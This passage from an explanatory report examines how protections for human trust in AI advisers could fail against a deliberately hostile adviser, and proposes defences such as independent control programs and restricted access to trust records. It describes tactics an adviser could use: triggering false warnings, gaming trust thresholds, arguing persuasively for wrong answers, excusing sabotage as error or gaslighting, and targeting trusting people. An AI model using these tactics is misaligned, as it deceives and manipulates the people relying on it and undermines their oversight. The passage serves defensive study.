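The experiments on forced reflection, warnings and high or low trust tested protection only against unintentional errors. The simulated AI misread photographs, the drone performed poorly in a storm, and the advisers in *Adjust for Trust* were sometimes wrong by chance or because the language model was weak. None of them timed its errors to exploit people's trust. The arithmetic for weight limits shows the effect of a limit at a given accuracy, but it is not a test on people.

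There is little evidence on how well protections work against actual attacks. The trivia teams recorded first answers and still lost points, but no comparison group skipped that step. Language models that replayed the games lost points despite a warning about deception. The promising result in the bail experiment, where people could ask for other explanations, came from only six law students. Musaffar and colleagues left the design of defences to future work. In a direct test, an attacker who knows how a protection works would target teams with and without it. Other teams would use the protection with an honest machine, to measure its drawbacks.

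Such an attacker might trigger the protection instead of avoiding it. A smuggler's accomplice who made the scanner report poor visibility could set off warnings about an adviser that was working well. Suppose a false warning, like the written message in the storm, led Boris to use his own judgement instead of the adviser's on 41 of every 100 containers. If he is right about 70% of containers on his own and the adviser is right about 86%, he would make six or seven more mistakes per 100 containers. After enough false warnings, he might also ignore a true one.

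A hostile adviser could also exploit fixed thresholds. If reasons for doubt appear only when trust is above 8, it could try to keep trust at 8. When trust is low, the same system asks for a supporting explanation, so the adviser could argue persuasively for a wrong answer. When asked for reasons against its advice, it could choose weak ones. A separate program that the adviser can't alter should therefore decide when to intervene and find the counterarguments.

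Repair messages can restore trust that a machine does not deserve. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) tested explanations from a partner that had led people into a hazard. People's view of the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity recovered when it said it had failed to detect the threat, but only their view of its ability recovered when it said it had knowingly chosen a fast but risky route. A hostile machine would therefore benefit from describing sabotage as a mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation, and a manipulator could also use that excuse.

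De Visser and colleagues also list denying fault, blaming someone else and claiming that no error occurred ("gas-lighting") as repair methods. These methods are meant to raise trust even when it should fall. They may not work well, since *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation. The same experiment found that people who generally tend to trust were more receptive to apologies, which might help an attacker decide whom to approach.

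The Beta model can illustrate how much trust an apology could preserve. If an apology halved the weight of the failure that cut Chen's trust from 0.90 to 0.75, her trust would fall only to 0.82. Without the apology, the adviser would need five more right answers to get back to 0.82. Dampening could also reduce the loss of trust, if a hostile adviser expressed doubt just before a deliberate error so that the error surprised people less.

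A team can reduce these risks by checking a repair message before accepting it. Someone other than the adviser's vendor should confirm the cause of the error and test the corrected system before the team relies on it as much as before.

### Protecting the records that trust models need

Records of advice, decisions and trust ratings help a team measure calibration, but an attacker can fit a trust model to the same records. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that limited data is enough to design a harmful teammate. They have made the details of their attack public, so a team cannot rely on the method staying secret, but it can still control who reads its records.

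Trust ratings are especially sensitive because trust is hard to estimate without them. Yet the interventions in *Adjust for Trust* need a new rating after every decision. The program that runs them could withhold the ratings, and all other information about the person, from the adviser. It could also delete individual ratings once they are no longer needed, and give auditors averages or a sample.

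The adviser needs the X-ray image to make a recommendation, but not the analysts' chat, their appraisals of each other or their first answers. A vendor may need outcomes to find and correct errors. The team could send these in batches without the analysts' names, so that the vendor can measure accuracy without learning whom the adviser could mislead most easily. The team should also restrict who can change the records, since false entries could make a warning system misjudge both the people and the machine.

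These restrictions also make honest adaptation harder. A helpful adviser without access to Chen's level of trust can't tell when she needs more explanation, so the separate program has to do that. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people when an assistant models their trust, which would also let the analysts object to how the team uses their ratings.

Withholding one team's records doesn't stop an attacker who has data from similar people, since Li and colleagues' trust model and Li and Yin's altered explanations worked on new participants. An attacker who wants to change only one recommendation may not need a trust model, so access controls would have to cover the adviser's software and the scanner's images as well as the records of how people react.
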